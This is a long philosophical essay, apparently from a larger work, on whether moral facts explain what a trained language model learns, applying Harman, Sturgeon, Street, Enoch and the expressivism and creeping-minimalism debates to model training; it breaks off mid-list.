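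## Whether moral facts explain what a trained model learns

The screening-off argument takes human responses as given and leaves open what produced them. If the wrongness of cruelty helps explain why people condemn it, it also indirectly helps explain why a model trained on their writing separates cruel acts from kind ones. Otherwise, it is hard to see how wrongness could affect the model. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether moral facts explain such things as people's moral responses, and nearly every argument in that debate has a counterpart for language models.

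### The proton and the burning cat

The modern debate starts with Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977). Harman imagines a physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber, an apparatus in which charged particles leave trails of vapour, and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's training partly explains this thought, since someone without it would see only a streak. But the explanation is better if we also assume that a proton caused the trail, and that is why the observation counts as evidence for the physicist's theory.

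In Harman's other case, you round a corner and see some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. You see that this is wrong without having to work it out. To explain why you had that thought, we should probably assume that the children are burning a cat and that you have a certain moral sensibility, perhaps from your upbringing. Harman sees no reason to also assume that burning the cat *is* wrong, because whether your thought is true seems irrelevant to why you had it.

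Harman accepts that the principle that it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering explains why the children's act is wrong. But he says it doesn't explain why you *think* the act is wrong, and only an explanation of the thinking would connect the principle with observation. Even if the children burn the cat precisely because it is wrong, he says, their belief that it is wrong explains what they do.

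Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, looks for the general principle that would turn this contrast into an objection to realism. Suppose we start out justified in believing that something has a certain property. On Schechter's preferred principle, we lose that justification if we have good reason to think that the best explanation of all our evidence does not involve the property, and the evidence doesn't itself entail that anything has it. The principle can't be simply that we know only those facts that help to explain our beliefs. You can see a pot on the stove and know that the water will boil, although the boiling hasn't happened yet and so doesn't help to explain your belief.

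A language model is like Harman's observer of the burning cat, except that its training can be fully documented. Harman could refer only in general terms to the moral education behind the observer's reaction. For Olmo 3, by contrast, anyone can look up the training text, the order in which the model received it and the rule for adjusting the weights. Liga and colleagues explained their models' verdicts in terms of prompts, components and annotators' choices, without needing to say whether the acts really were wrong, as Harman would expect.

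Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. We might one day explain colour vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and nervous systems. We would then say that facts about colour reduce to facts about those things, not that nothing has a colour. Moral facts might similarly reduce to facts about interests and social roles. As *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism* points out, Harman's objection strictly applies only to certain non-reductive kinds of realism, and elsewhere he argued that moral facts reduce to facts about agents' motives.

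Harman worried that nobody had a convincing reduction of moral facts. We tolerate a vague reduction of colour because colours remain useful in explanations. For example, a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Facts about the average American citizen never explain an observation directly, but we accept them because we can define them exactly in terms of facts about actual citizens. Harman thought moral facts were neither useful in explanations nor exactly definable in terms of other facts.

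### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral explanations* (1985) that we use moral facts in explanations all the time. Hitler's depravity helps explain why he ordered the extermination of the Jews. Slavery was especially bad in Europe and North America in the 18th and 19th centuries, which helps explain why widespread opposition to it arose then.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the test behind these examples. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, then the fact would still have held had the assumption been false, and we could have explained it just as well. So we should imagine that Hitler was not depraved and ask whether he would still have given the order.

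To imagine that Hitler was not depraved, we have to change something else about him. Moral properties *supervene* on natural ones, which means that two people or two acts cannot differ morally without also differing in some other way. A Hitler who was not depraved would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that led to the order, so he would not have given it. Likewise, if the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been pointlessly cruel, and you would probably not have condemned them. Sturgeon adds that this depends on the observer. Someone who hates children and assumes that any child having fun must be misbehaving would have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of the act does not explain that person's judgment.

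Harman may instead have wanted us to imagine that the children burn the cat exactly as before, with the same pain and malice, but that it isn't wrong. Sturgeon concedes that you might still condemn them, but replies that physics does no better if we treat it the same way. If the physicist's theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails did not indicate protons, the physicist would still see the trail and think that a proton had passed.

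Hypothetical results from testing a model on 100 acts show where the two philosophers disagree. Assume for simplicity that an act is wrong if and only if it causes needless pain.

| | Wrong | Not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causes needless pain | 50 acts, of which the model marks 45 | No acts |
| Causes no needless pain | No acts | 50 acts, of which the model marks 5 |

The model marks 90 per cent of the wrong acts and 10 per cent of the others, so its marks depend on wrongness in the sense that Sturgeon's test requires. Harman wants to know whether wrongness makes any difference once we have taken account of the pain. That means comparing

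P(mark | pain, wrong) with P(mark | pain, not wrong)

and there are no acts from which to estimate the probability on the right. More testing will not help, because supervenience guarantees that the cell stays empty. A researcher can discover that a model's verdicts depend on pain. No further experiment of this kind can show whether the pain's being wrong contributed anything.

In a 1986 rejoinder, Harman argued that a property can pass Sturgeon's test without explaining anything. When a train passes a station on a sunny day, its shadow crosses the platform and the platform shakes. If the shadow had not crossed the platform, the platform would not have shaken, because there would have been no train. Yet the shadow does not cause the shaking. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a moral example, in which Charles believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when that was not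 easy. Her keeping her word already explains his belief, so her goodness seems to add nothing to the explanation.

A naturalist can answer that this treats goodness as something extra. If Alice's goodness on that occasion was simply her keeping her word at some sacrifice, then an explanation that cites her keeping her word already cites her goodness, much as one that cites H2O cites water. On this view, Hitler's racism and paranoia don't compete with his depravity as explanations, because his depravity consisted in them. Non-naturalists can't say this, because they hold that moral facts are distinct from all natural facts. As Schechter observes, they will presumably treat "Hitler did it because he was depraved" as shorthand for an explanation in natural terms.

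### Imagining that the act was not wrong

For a model, Sturgeon's test can concern either its verdict on a particular act or its having learned to give such verdicts at all.

The verdict is easier to study. Sinclair (2012), in *Expressivist Explanations*, imagines Gilbert, who judges that setting fire to cats is wrong. Suppose that it is wrong because it causes unnecessary pain. To imagine it as permissible, we have to imagine that it causes none, perhaps in a world where fire doesn't always burn what it touches. If Gilbert objects to the pain, he will not object in that world. If he objects because scripture forbids burning cats, he will still object, so the wrongness of the act does not explain his judgment.

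A researcher could give a model the same case of children burning a cat, but set it in a country where fire only tickles and cats seek it out. If the internal pattern that usually accompanies condemnation fades, it depends on something like harm. If it persists, it may depend on the words "cat" and "fire" appearing together. The researcher needs a moral view to choose what to change. Someone who thinks the act is wrong because of the children's malice would keep the pain and make the burning an accident. The experiment can show which natural features the model responds to, but we still have to supply the claim that those features make acts wrong.

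To ask why the model learned the pattern, we have to imagine a different history. Suppose children had never minded being mocked when they cried, so mocking them had never been wrong. Parents would not have stepped in, nobody would have written bitterly about it decades later, and the training text would have contained less condemnation of it. A model trained on that text would probably treat mocking differently. So the test gives Sturgeon's result again, and again this is because we removed the wrongness by removing the suffering.

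Now suppose instead that every natural fact stays the same and only the wrongness disappears. The training text is then identical, down to the last token. Training consists of arithmetic on that text together with some random numbers, so identical inputs give identical weights, and the model would mark the mocking exactly as before. With a human observer, Harman had to rely on a general picture of psychology to reach this conclusion. With a model, it follows from how training works. (The point about the arithmetic survives even if basic moral truths are necessary and the supposition is therefore impossible, because it only requires that wrongness is not among the inputs.)

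This does not settle the question in Harman's favor, because the same reasoning would rule out plainly correct explanations. Pure water boils at 100°C at sea level, and models reliably give that figure. Suppose that water had boiled at 90°C but every book and web page had stayed the same. The models would still give 100°C. Nobody would infer that the boiling point of water has nothing to do with why models give the figure they do. The boiling point explains why the text gives 100°C, and the text explains why the models do. Holding the text fixed blocks the boiling point's effect on the models.

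A fair test therefore has to let the fact influence the text in whatever way it normally would. Facts about water reached the text because people heated water, read thermometers and wrote down the results. A realist needs a comparable account of how wrongness influenced what people wrote, and different realists have very different resources for giving one.

### What a complete record of training changes

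Non-naturalists can say that people know moral truths through intuition or rational insight, and we understand the brain too poorly to rule out such a capacity. There is much less room for one in a language model, because every change to its weights results from applying a recorded rule to recorded text. Researchers do not understand everything the trained network does, but they know what went into it. If non-natural facts cannot cause natural events, as Schechter takes non-naturalists to hold, then they caused none of the changes to the weights.

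The non-naturalist can reasonably attribute the insight to the people who wrote the text, but then the model adds nothing to the case for insight. That case depends entirely on whether the non-naturalist is right about what explains human moral beliefs, which was already in dispute before language models existed.

Alternatively, the non-naturalist can deny that all explanations are causal. *Scientific Naturalism and the Explanation of Moral Beliefs* defends such a reply for human beings. When we ask why we believe that human trafficking is wrong, we think of the reasons that show it to be wrong, and a critic who allows only scientific explanations has assumed that nobody ever grasps such reasons. Mathematics offers some support, since, as Sinclair notes, we are happy to say that Jane believes 7 + 5 = 12 because 7 + 5 *is* 12, though nobody thinks the sum caused her belief. We might also say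 that a pocket calculator displays 12 because 7 + 5 is 12, even when we know how its circuits produce the answer.

Arithmetic, though, explains why a calculator's answers agree with counting, weighing and every other calculator, which the circuit diagram alone does not. We can check those answers without consulting the people who built the calculator. We check a language model's moral verdicts against what people judge on reflection, but the model also learned from people's judgments, so we don't need moral truth to explain the agreement. The non-naturalist would need independent grounds for thinking that the model grasps reasons at all before saying that it grasped the reasons against trafficking.

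None of this is a problem for a naturalist who identifies wrongness with some natural property. Schechter mentions the view that rightness just is maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and the view that it is being what one's community would approve of if fully informed. Preferences and approval already explain many things, so on either view rightness doesn't have to explain anything further. Similarly, if wrongness is a certain sort of needless suffering, then a complete account of training that includes the suffering already includes wrongness under another name. Suffering affected what people wrote in diaries, court records and novels, and the model learned from these texts. The naturalist can therefore say that wrongness was among the patterns in the data, and no discovery about the training procedure could refute this.

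Schechter's second example is a response-dependent view, so response-dependence theorists can use this answer too. Naturalists who deny that wrongness reduces to other natural properties, as Cornell realists usually do, must also show that wrongness explains something that suffering and condemnation don't, because they have introduced a new kind of natural fact.

### Explaining by programming

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a theory in the late 1980s that may help them. Suppose that a sealed flask of water cracks as the water boils. A particular molecule caused the crack by striking the glass at a weak point, but the flask also cracked because the water was so hot. At that temperature some molecule or other was almost bound to strike hard enough, so Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs* for the crack, though it does not itself strike the glass. A program explanation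 cites a higher-level property whose presence ensures that there is some lower-level property to produce the effect. From it we also learn that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed, which we would not learn from an account of the molecule alone.

The exclusion argument fails against temperature, and some realists think it fails against moral properties for the same reason. Sinclair considers a protest that breaks out because of injustice. Perhaps the injustice consisted in unequal wages, but the protest would also have happened if the injustice had been unequal treatment by the courts, and would not have happened without some injustice. "Injustice caused the protest" then seems a more general explanation than any that mentions only wages.

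Explanations of this kind suit language models well. A model learns to mark mocking as wrong from many documents, and removing any one of them would almost certainly not change the result. The sensible explanation is that the text was full of condemnation of mocking and similar acts, and that this property of the text programs for the pattern in the weights.

But here condemnation programs for the model's pattern, and it competes with wrongness as an explanation. A property programs for an effect by ensuring that something causes it, as a high enough temperature ensures that some molecule will crack the flask. An act's wrongness does not ensure that anyone notices it, let alone writes about it, and people have condemned many harmless things, such as writing with the left hand. When people condemn harmless acts or fail to condemn wrong ones, training a model to predict text directly favours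 matching what they condemn. Wrongness could at best program for the model's pattern where people tend to recognise it. The Cornell realist can fairly reply that explanations in the social sciences are often this loose, and that a tendency is enough.

Critics also object that program explanations are useful only to people who don't know the details. Someone who could follow every molecule in the flask wouldn't need to mention the temperature. A complete training record brings researchers closer to that position than historians of a revolution can ever get. I think higher-level explanations are still useful, because a list of billions of weight changes doesn't readily show which of them mattered or what would have happened with different documents. But a moral explanation has to compete with very detailed alternatives. Leiter (2001) complains in *Moral facts and best explanations* that the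 exchange between Harman and Sturgeon distracted philosophers from this competition, and that nobody has shown that moral facts will figure in the best explanation of the world.

Even a successful program explanation might not favour realism. Sinclair argues that expressivists can fully accept moral explanations. On his account, people apply a moral word in response to certain natural features, and the word picks out those features when they use it in an explanation. Someone who thinks that unequal wealth is unjust and says that injustice caused the revolution of 1917 is committed to saying that unequal wealth caused it. Two people can agree about the cause of an event while giving opposite moral explanations of it. One may say that the immorality of Wall Street bankers caused the financial crisis of 2008 and another that their virtue did, when both mean that the bankers' greed caused it.

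So a researcher who says that a model learned to mark cruelty because cruelty is wrong may be making an ordinary claim about the influence of suffering on text, in words that also express disapproval. Sinclair concludes that moral explanations cannot decide between expressivism and its rivals. (James Dreier's proposal to separate these views by explanation concerns a different matter, namely what makes a state of mind a moral judgment in the first place.)

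### Two replies that do not depend on causes

In *Do Normative Facts Matter . . . to What Is Feasible?* (2020), Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord put the burden of argument on anyone who trusts their own moral judgment. They discuss climate agreements that would require sacrifices from some countries. People may be more willing to make a sacrifice if they can see that the agreement is just, so its justice may help make it feasible. An obvious objection is that believing the agreement is just would have the same effect, even if it were not. Brennan and Sayre-McCord accept this, and also that such beliefs are often wrong. But they argue that we have reason to think people sometimes make moral judgments because those judgments are true, and that a fact can have an effect by way of people's psychology.

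The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the core of their argument as a *tu quoque*, or "you too". Suppose you think that your belief that cruelty is wrong is justified, and that a belief is justified only if it is appropriately sensitive to the truth. Then you are committed to thinking that you believe cruelty is wrong partly because it is wrong, so you can't comfortably add that its wrongness explains nothing.

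The argument also applies to people who trust a model, such as a developer who claims that its moral verdicts are right and that this is no accident. If sensitivity to the truth requires an explanatory link, the developer has to believe that moral facts influenced the training, most likely through the people who wrote the text and rated the answers. But the developer's having to believe this doesn't show that it is true. An error theorist will reject the claim that the model's verdicts are right, because error theory holds that every judgment that an act is wrong is false. The developer's confidence in the model also can't serve as evidence for the link, because it presupposes the link.

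David Enoch, a defender of non-naturalist realism, is willing to grant Harman's point about explanation. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, he compares moral facts with numbers. Many philosophers believe in numbers because science can't do without them. Enoch argues that we can't do without irreducibly normative truths when we deliberate. If you are seriously trying to decide between two careers, you assume that there is an answer to what you should do, and that you are trying to discover it rather than make it up. Enoch holds that being indispensable to deliberation is as good a reason for believing in something as being indispensable to scientific explanation. In his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism*, he adds that it begs the question to accept only explanatory indispensability as a reason for belief.

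Schechter lists several worries about this. Perhaps deliberation requires only that we do not assume there is no answer, which is weaker than assuming there is one. Deliberation also aims at a decision rather than knowledge, so what it requires may not be a good guide to what is true. For example, we might have to assume we have free will whenever we make a choice, and still not have it. *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability* likewise argues that the two kinds of indispensability differ in a way that lets us accept the scientific argument without accepting Enoch's.

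If Enoch is right, the contents of a language model hardly matter to whether realism is true. His argument would be just as strong if every moral pattern in every model came from human habits of speech. I can see only one way models might bear on it. The argument requires that assuming an independent answer be indispensable to deliberation, so a system that weighed reasons and reached decisions without that assumption would be a counterexample. Enoch's defenders would probably deny that the system was deliberating, and both sides would then have to agree on what deliberation is before we could learn anything from the system's internals.

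### Street's dilemma and the third factor

Harman asked whether moral facts explain our moral beliefs, and Sharon Street asks how those beliefs could be right if they don't. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People across many cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone's kindness is a reason to be kind in return. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to share some of the underlying tendencies. Street admits that parts of this picture are speculative and says her conclusions depend on its outlines being right.

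Realists must explain how this influence relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match those truths. In a passage reproduced in a University of Notre Dame handout, Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and leaving the course to the wind and tides. If there is a relation, the realist presumably thinks that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths. Street considers this bad science, because we can explain why people value their children by the fact that those who did raised more of them, and saying that they were also right adds nothing to the explanation. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail, but most realists have looked for an alternative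 to both options.

For a language model, Street's opening premise needs no speculation. In pretraining, the algorithm tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for each token is

loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a passage calls mocking a crying child "cruel" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69. Whether mocking really is cruel does not enter into the calculation.

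Even if moral facts don't enter into the training calculation, a model could be right about morality for reasons other than luck. The boiling point of water doesn't enter into the calculation either, but models get it right because they predict what people wrote, and people had measured it. Similarly, if people are fairly reliable about morality, a model that predicts their considered judgments will be fairly reliable too, and we don't need a second coincidence to explain why. Street's problem then arises one step earlier, for the people who wrote the text, because they are products of natural selection. A model never evolved, but it could still learn evolutionary biases from what they wrote.

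Schechter thinks that the most plausible direct answer for realists is a *third-factor* explanation, in which something else accounts for both the moral truths and our beliefs about them. In a simplified example due to Enoch, natural selection led our ancestors to think well of what helped them survive. Survival is in fact generally good. So their beliefs were roughly right, although no moral fact caused them and no belief made anything good. A similar explanation for a language model might use suffering:

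suffering → human condemnation → text → model

suffering → wrongness

The upper line's arrows are causal, and the lower line's arrow means that the suffering makes the act wrong. If both lines are correct, the model's pattern will tend to coincide with wrongness, and a non-naturalist can explain why without claiming that wrongness affected the training.

Critics object that this assumes a moral claim, that suffering makes acts wrong, in order to defend our knowledge of moral claims. Schechter thinks the assumption is legitimate, because the realist has been asked to explain our reliability, not to prove it. I find that persuasive as an answer to Street, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use a model as evidence. If we delete the lower line, as an error theorist would, the suffering, the condemnation, the text and the model all stay the same. So a realist who relies on a third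 factor can explain why a model might be right about morality, but in doing so accepts that nothing in the model would be different if there were no moral facts.

Street's solution is to give up independence and hold that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Schechter doubts that this removes the puzzle altogether. Moral truth could depend on our minds in many ways, including ways that would make most of our moral beliefs false. Someone who thinks the dependence makes most of those beliefs true must also explain why it takes that form.

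### Which premise gives which verdict

People can agree on every detail of how a model was trained and still disagree about whether wrongness helped shape the model, because they already hold different beliefs about wrongness and explanation.

| Premise | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|
| Wrongness is a natural property, such as causing needless suffering, that influenced what people wrote | Wrongness helps to explain what the model learned |
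| Wrongness consists in the disapproval of suitably placed people | It helps to explain what the model learned, so far as actual writers' disapproval reflects theirs |
| Wrongness is natural but does not reduce to anything else | It helps only if it explains something that suffering and condemnation do not |
| Wrongness is non-natural, and only causes can explain what a model learns | It explains nothing in the model |
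| Wrongness is non-natural, and suffering accounts for both wrongness and condemnation | It explains nothing in the model, but the model may still be reliable |
| Normative truths earn belief through deliberation alone | The model has almost no bearing on whether there are any |

Of these premises, the claim that wrongness is a natural property gives moral facts the most direct explanatory role. One might hope that a model could help to establish it, because researchers could look for the natural property that best explains the pattern in the weights and propose that this property is wrongness.

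Millum's *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* gives a reason to doubt that this would work. Millum uses a biological account of morality's function to identify a natural kind that could play the explanatory role naturalists assign to moral facts, then argues that identifying this kind is not enough to identify what is good. Suppose researchers found that the pattern in a model followed whatever keeps a group cooperating. That might explain much of why people praise loyalty and condemn cheating. But the pattern would also cover loyalty within a well-run criminal gang, and we would still have to decide whether that loyalty was good.

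## Expressivism, minimal truth and what it is to represent something as wrong

According to expressivists, deciding whether a gang's loyalty is good means settling on an attitude towards it, even when you know every fact about the gang. If they are right that moral judgments are attitudes of this kind, a researcher looking for one inside a model needs to know what taking such an attitude would look like there.

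### From Ayer to Gibbard

Expressivism grew out of an older view called non-cognitivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists think that moral statements have no substantial truth conditions, and that people who make them typically express something closer to desire or approval than to belief. In 1936, Ayer accepted the consequence that "Stealing money is wrong" is neither true nor false.

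People talk as if moral sentences stated facts. They say it is true that slavery was wrong, or that a thief knew stealing was wrong. They also use moral words inside longer sentences, such as "If mocking a child is wrong, then paying someone to mock a child is wrong." A person with no opinion about mocking can accept that sentence, so its first half can't express disapproval of mocking. But anyone who accepts the sentence and thinks mocking a child is wrong should conclude that paying someone to do it is wrong, and this inference works only if "wrong" means the same thing throughout. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem for expressivism.

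Simon Blackburn's early answer was a logic of attitudes. On his account, to accept the "if" sentence is roughly to disapprove of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of mocking while tolerating people who pay for it. Someone who disapproves of this combination and has it anyway has attitudes that clash, and the clash takes the place of a contradiction. In 2003, Allan Gibbard appealed to plans instead. Plans can conflict much as beliefs can, since nobody can consistently plan both to stay in this evening and to go out. They can also be conditional, so Gibbard could treat a mixed sentence as ruling out certain combinations of facts and plans. Critics still doubt that either account covers every sentence that contains moral words.

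### How minimalism works

For talk of truth and knowledge, Blackburn and Gibbard turned to minimalism. On a minimalist theory, to call it true that snow is white is just to claim that snow is white. The word "true" is still useful, because someone can say "Everything Kant said is true" without repeating it all. Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, lists four equivalences that quasi-realists accept:

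- "P" is true if and only if P.
- "P" expresses a belief if and only if "P" is the sort of sentence that can be true or false.
- x has the property of being F if and only if "x is F" is true.
- "P" represents x as F if and only if "P" has the truth condition that x is F.

Minimalists add that there is nothing more to truth, belief, properties or representation than this, and that none of these notions explains anything substantial.

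Suppose someone disapproves of mocking a crying child and says that it is wrong. The first equivalence allows them to add that this is true. Their sentence can therefore be true, so by the second equivalence it expresses a belief. It follows from the third that mocking the child has the property of being wrong, and from the fourth that the sentence represents mocking the child as wrong. If a fact is simply a truth, it is also a fact that mocking the child is wrong. Each step requires only the speaker's initial disapproval and some rules for using words.

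A quasi-realist can even accept stance-independence. Suppose somebody says that mocking the child would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it and nobody objected. The quasi-realist reads this as disapproval of the mocking in that imagined situation as well as in this one. Someone who says that universal approval would make it fine is taking a different moral stand, which a quasi-realist can reject as nasty. Richard Boyd, a leading Cornell realist, defined moral realism by three theses. Simpson (2017) reports in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* that Blackburn, a quasi-realist, wrote of them in 2015, "I agree to all these claims".

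### What is left to disagree about

James Dreier named this difficulty "creeping minimalism" in 2004. Minimalism starts with truth and spreads to belief, property and representation, and each time expressivists can use another word that philosophers had relied on to distinguish them from realists. Once realists and expressivists say all the same things, it is hard to see what they disagree about. Some philosophers think this is a problem for expressivism, but Blackburn has sometimes claimed that realism is the view that loses its content. If the two views did become indistinguishable, no evidence could favor one over the other, because there would no longer be two hypotheses to compare.

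Dreier's solution was to look at what each side says a moral judgment consists in. Suppose that Edith said that abortion is wrong, and complete the sentence "Edith's having said this consists in nothing more than …". A realist will mention wrongness, and say that Edith stands in some relation to it. An expressivist will say that Edith voiced a certain attitude to abortion. Both may agree that abortion has or lacks the property of being wrong, but only the realist needs the property to complete the sentence. (Unlike Harman, Dreier is not asking what causes people to judge as they do.)

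This fits well with some recent forms of expressivism. Michael Ridge and others accept the same theory of truth conditions for moral sentences as everyone else, which makes the Frege–Geach problem much less serious. They claim only that attitudes explain why moral sentences have those truth conditions.

Chrisman (2008), in *Expressivism, Inferentialism, and Saving the Debate*, rejects Dreier's solution partly because it has trouble with false beliefs. Suppose Suzy falsely believes that some act of torture is permissible. Her belief can't consist in a relation to the fact that the act is permissible, because there is no such fact. A realist can reply that Suzy has the concept of permissibility, which refers to a property that this act lacks. But many error theorists wouldn't want to say that moral words refer even to a property that nothing has, and they still disagree with expressivists,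 because they think that moral judgments are beliefs.

Simpson therefore redraws the line. The astronomer Le Verrier had beliefs about Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, and these beliefs still represented the world, wrongly, as containing a planet. So a theory can treat a kind of thought as representational without supplying anything for it to represent. Simpson contrasts expressivism with *representationalism*, the view that representation explains what moral words and thoughts mean, and error theorists and realists then fall on the same side. Applied to the word "wrong", with arrows running from what explains to what it explains, one representationalist view and the expressivist view look like this:

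tracks wrongness → represents acts as wrong → means *wrong*

expresses disapproval or a plan → means *wrong* → represents acts as wrong

An expressivist who accepts minimalism can also say that "wrong" represents acts as wrong, as long as this claim comes after the explanation of the word's meaning and is not part of it.

### Three objections to the explanatory test

Golub argues in *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism* that a consistent minimalist can't use Simpson's test to separate quasi-realism from realism. If "representation" means the general relation between language and the world that traditional theories of meaning rely on, a thorough minimalist denies that it explains meaning anywhere, even in talk about tables. By Simpson's test, the minimalist would then be no more of a realist about tables than about cruelty, but Blackburn and Gibbard want to treat the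 two differently.

"Representation" could instead mean tracking, a causal relation in which a word or mental state varies with something in the surroundings, as "red" varies with red things. Minimalists can accept tracking for tables and reject it for ethics. But non-naturalist realists such as Enoch also reject it for ethics, because they think moral facts cause nothing, so a tracking test would class them with the expressivists. The test may do the same to Frank Jackson's naturalism, since Jackson thinks an idealised version of our ordinary moral theory fixes what moral words mean. Golub considers counting a view as realist if it uses either kind of explanation, but replies that this brings back the general relation the minimalist has given up. Golub concludes that expressivists who are minimalists should regard their view as compatible with genuine realism.

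The first half of this dilemma depends on requiring that the test make sense to a minimalist. Golub acknowledges that many realists will not accept that requirement, and they have no obvious reason to.

*The Failures of Mainstream Solutions to the Problem of Creeping Minimalism*, by Lu, raises a more radical objection by extending minimalism to explanation itself. On Lu's definition, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a claim explains something for a person in a context if it adequately answers that person's question "Why?". A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow in optics, but the shadow and the angle of the sun may explain the height in a calculation. Similarly, a realist may sometimes answer "Why does John believe that stealing is wrong?" with "Because everyone hates thieves", and an expressivist may sometimes answer that John represents the world that way. Dreier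 and Simpson need one of these answers to be fundamental. Lu argues that a minimalist about explanation can't say that, and that if "fundamental" means reducible to physics, we would have to be anti-realists about almost every subject except physics.

Lu's definition of explanation is very broad. In one of Lu's examples, parents have told their child that the family's dead dog went to an animal retirement home. When the child asks why the dog no longer wants to visit, the mother replies that it is happy in its new home. This counts as an explanation for the child, although both the reply and what it is meant to explain are false. By the same standard, a researcher could not distinguish a correct account of a model's behaviour from one that merely satisfied the person who asked. Expressivists also had a reason to be minimalists about truth, because people ordinarily call moral claims true.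 They have no such reason from ordinary speech to be minimalists about what a judgment consists in. They could accept minimalism about truth but not about explanation, though some philosophers think that any place to stop extending minimalism is arbitrary.

Akhlaghi argues that such exchanges don't end because philosophers have run two problems together. One is how to distinguish realism from quasi-realism *assuming* that minimalism is correct. The other is how to distinguish them given only that quasi-realists accept minimalism and realists don't. Akhlaghi considers the second more serious, since a realist can escape the first by denying minimalism. To solve the second, realists could write TRUTH and PROPERTY in capitals for their weightier notions and leave the lower-case words to the quasi-realists, but many minimalists think the capitalised words are unintelligible, so they can't accept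 this as a description of what they deny. Some realists, in turn, can't accept Dreier's test, because they think the main dispute is about what exists and Dreier has turned it into one about meaning. Akhlaghi concludes that no way of drawing the distinction will satisfy both sides.

A line between realism and quasi-realism need not satisfy both sides to be useful. Someone who only wants to know whether a model could supply evidence can try the question in each side's terms. In the realist's terms, these are two hypotheses, and a finding might favour one of them. In Golub's terms, they need not be rivals, so no finding has to favour either. Dreier (2018), in *The real and the quasi-real*, gives up the search for a single correct line and allows that different lines suit different purposes. The explanatory line is the most useful for studying models because it depends on what makes an internal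 state a moral judgment, and researchers are already describing models' internal states.

### A mechanism that mentions no wrongness

A complete account of how a model comes to call the mocking wrong would begin with the tokens of the sentence, list the components that process them, give the directions along which the activations move, and end with a high probability for the word "wrong". Liga and colleagues have parts of such an account for their models. Wrongness would appear in the full account only as a word in the output. If the model's moral judgment consists in the process described, we don't need a moral property to explain it, and by Dreier's test that seems to support expressivism.

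But a similar account of how the model completes "The capital of France is" would list tokens, components and directions but no city, and nobody would conclude from this that statements about capitals express attitudes. On every subject, an account in terms of activations leaves out whatever the model's states are about. Likewise, a chemist could describe all the ink on Yetman's map of Toronto without mentioning a street.

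The account also leaves out disapproval and plans, which the expressivist would use to complete Dreier's sentence. A researcher who labels one of the directions "disapproval" has interpreted it, just as much as one who labels it "wrongness". Lu grants that a neuroscientific explanation of why John says that stealing is wrong, in terms of the brain processes behind moral thinking and speech, need not involve any metaethical theory. An explanation in terms of a model's circuits need not involve one either.

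We need a theory of content to get from a mechanism to what its states mean, and realists have several. A Cornell realist can say that a direction in a model represents wrongness if wrongness helps to regulate when the direction is active, through its influence on the people who wrote the training text. On a view like Jackson's, a direction would represent wrongness by having the right place in a network of ordinary moral opinions, such as that cruelty is wrong, that wrongdoers deserve blame and that promises should be kept. A direction could have such a place. Non-naturalists need a relation to moral facts that isn't causal, and they would have to specify it for people before anyone could look for it in a model.

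Evidence that a direction tracks something like needless suffering would not decide between these theories and expressivism. Sinclair argued that expressivists can agree that wrongness causes people's verdicts, and Christine Tiefensee, whose work Simpson discusses, makes a similar point about tracking. Simpson replies, in defence of the explanatory test, that expressivists can accept the tracking but deny that it gives the word "wrong" its meaning. That may well save the distinction, but the two sides then agree about everything a study of tracking could measure.

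Two imaginary models illustrate the remaining disagreement. In the first, a pattern that leads to refusals, reproaches and warnings tracks harm. In the second, a pattern with the same effects tracks disobedience. When a child refuses an order to mock a classmate, the first model calls the refusal right and the second calls it wrong. If what a pattern tracks determines what it represents, the first model is talking about harm and the second about disobedience, so both may be correct. If the pattern's role in blame and advice determines what it represents, the models contradict each other. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar story about two human communities to argue against Cornell realism, and they expected readers to feel that the communities really do disagree. Someone who knew every weight in both models would still have to rely on that feeling, or on a general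 theory of meaning, to decide whether the models disagree.

### Whether a model judges anything

Perhaps a language model only represents other people's moral judgments and makes none of its own. An anthropologist can learn to predict which acts a village will condemn without condemning any of them. Realists and expressivists agree that "The villagers think it wrong to whistle at night" expresses an ordinary factual belief. If the pattern in a model likewise represents only what other people think is wrong, it is not an example of the moral judgments that realists and expressivists disagree about.

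Pretraining gives some support to this comparison. A base model has to continue a sermon and a bully's boast equally well, so a pattern that tracks what the particular writer condemns is useful for predicting the text. Post-training gives a model a more consistent voice of its own, but its verdicts might still amount to predictions of what a decent assistant would say.

Lu proposes a threshold, in *Meta-ethics and AI*, for when an AI system has an ethics of its own and doesn't merely carry out its designers'. The system must have three capacities that work together:

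- *Moral reasoning* is the capacity to derive the principles it should follow, as well as to apply principles that someone has supplied.
- *Moral intentionality* is intending to do what is right on the basis of principles derived in that way. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because of programmed rules doesn't have it.
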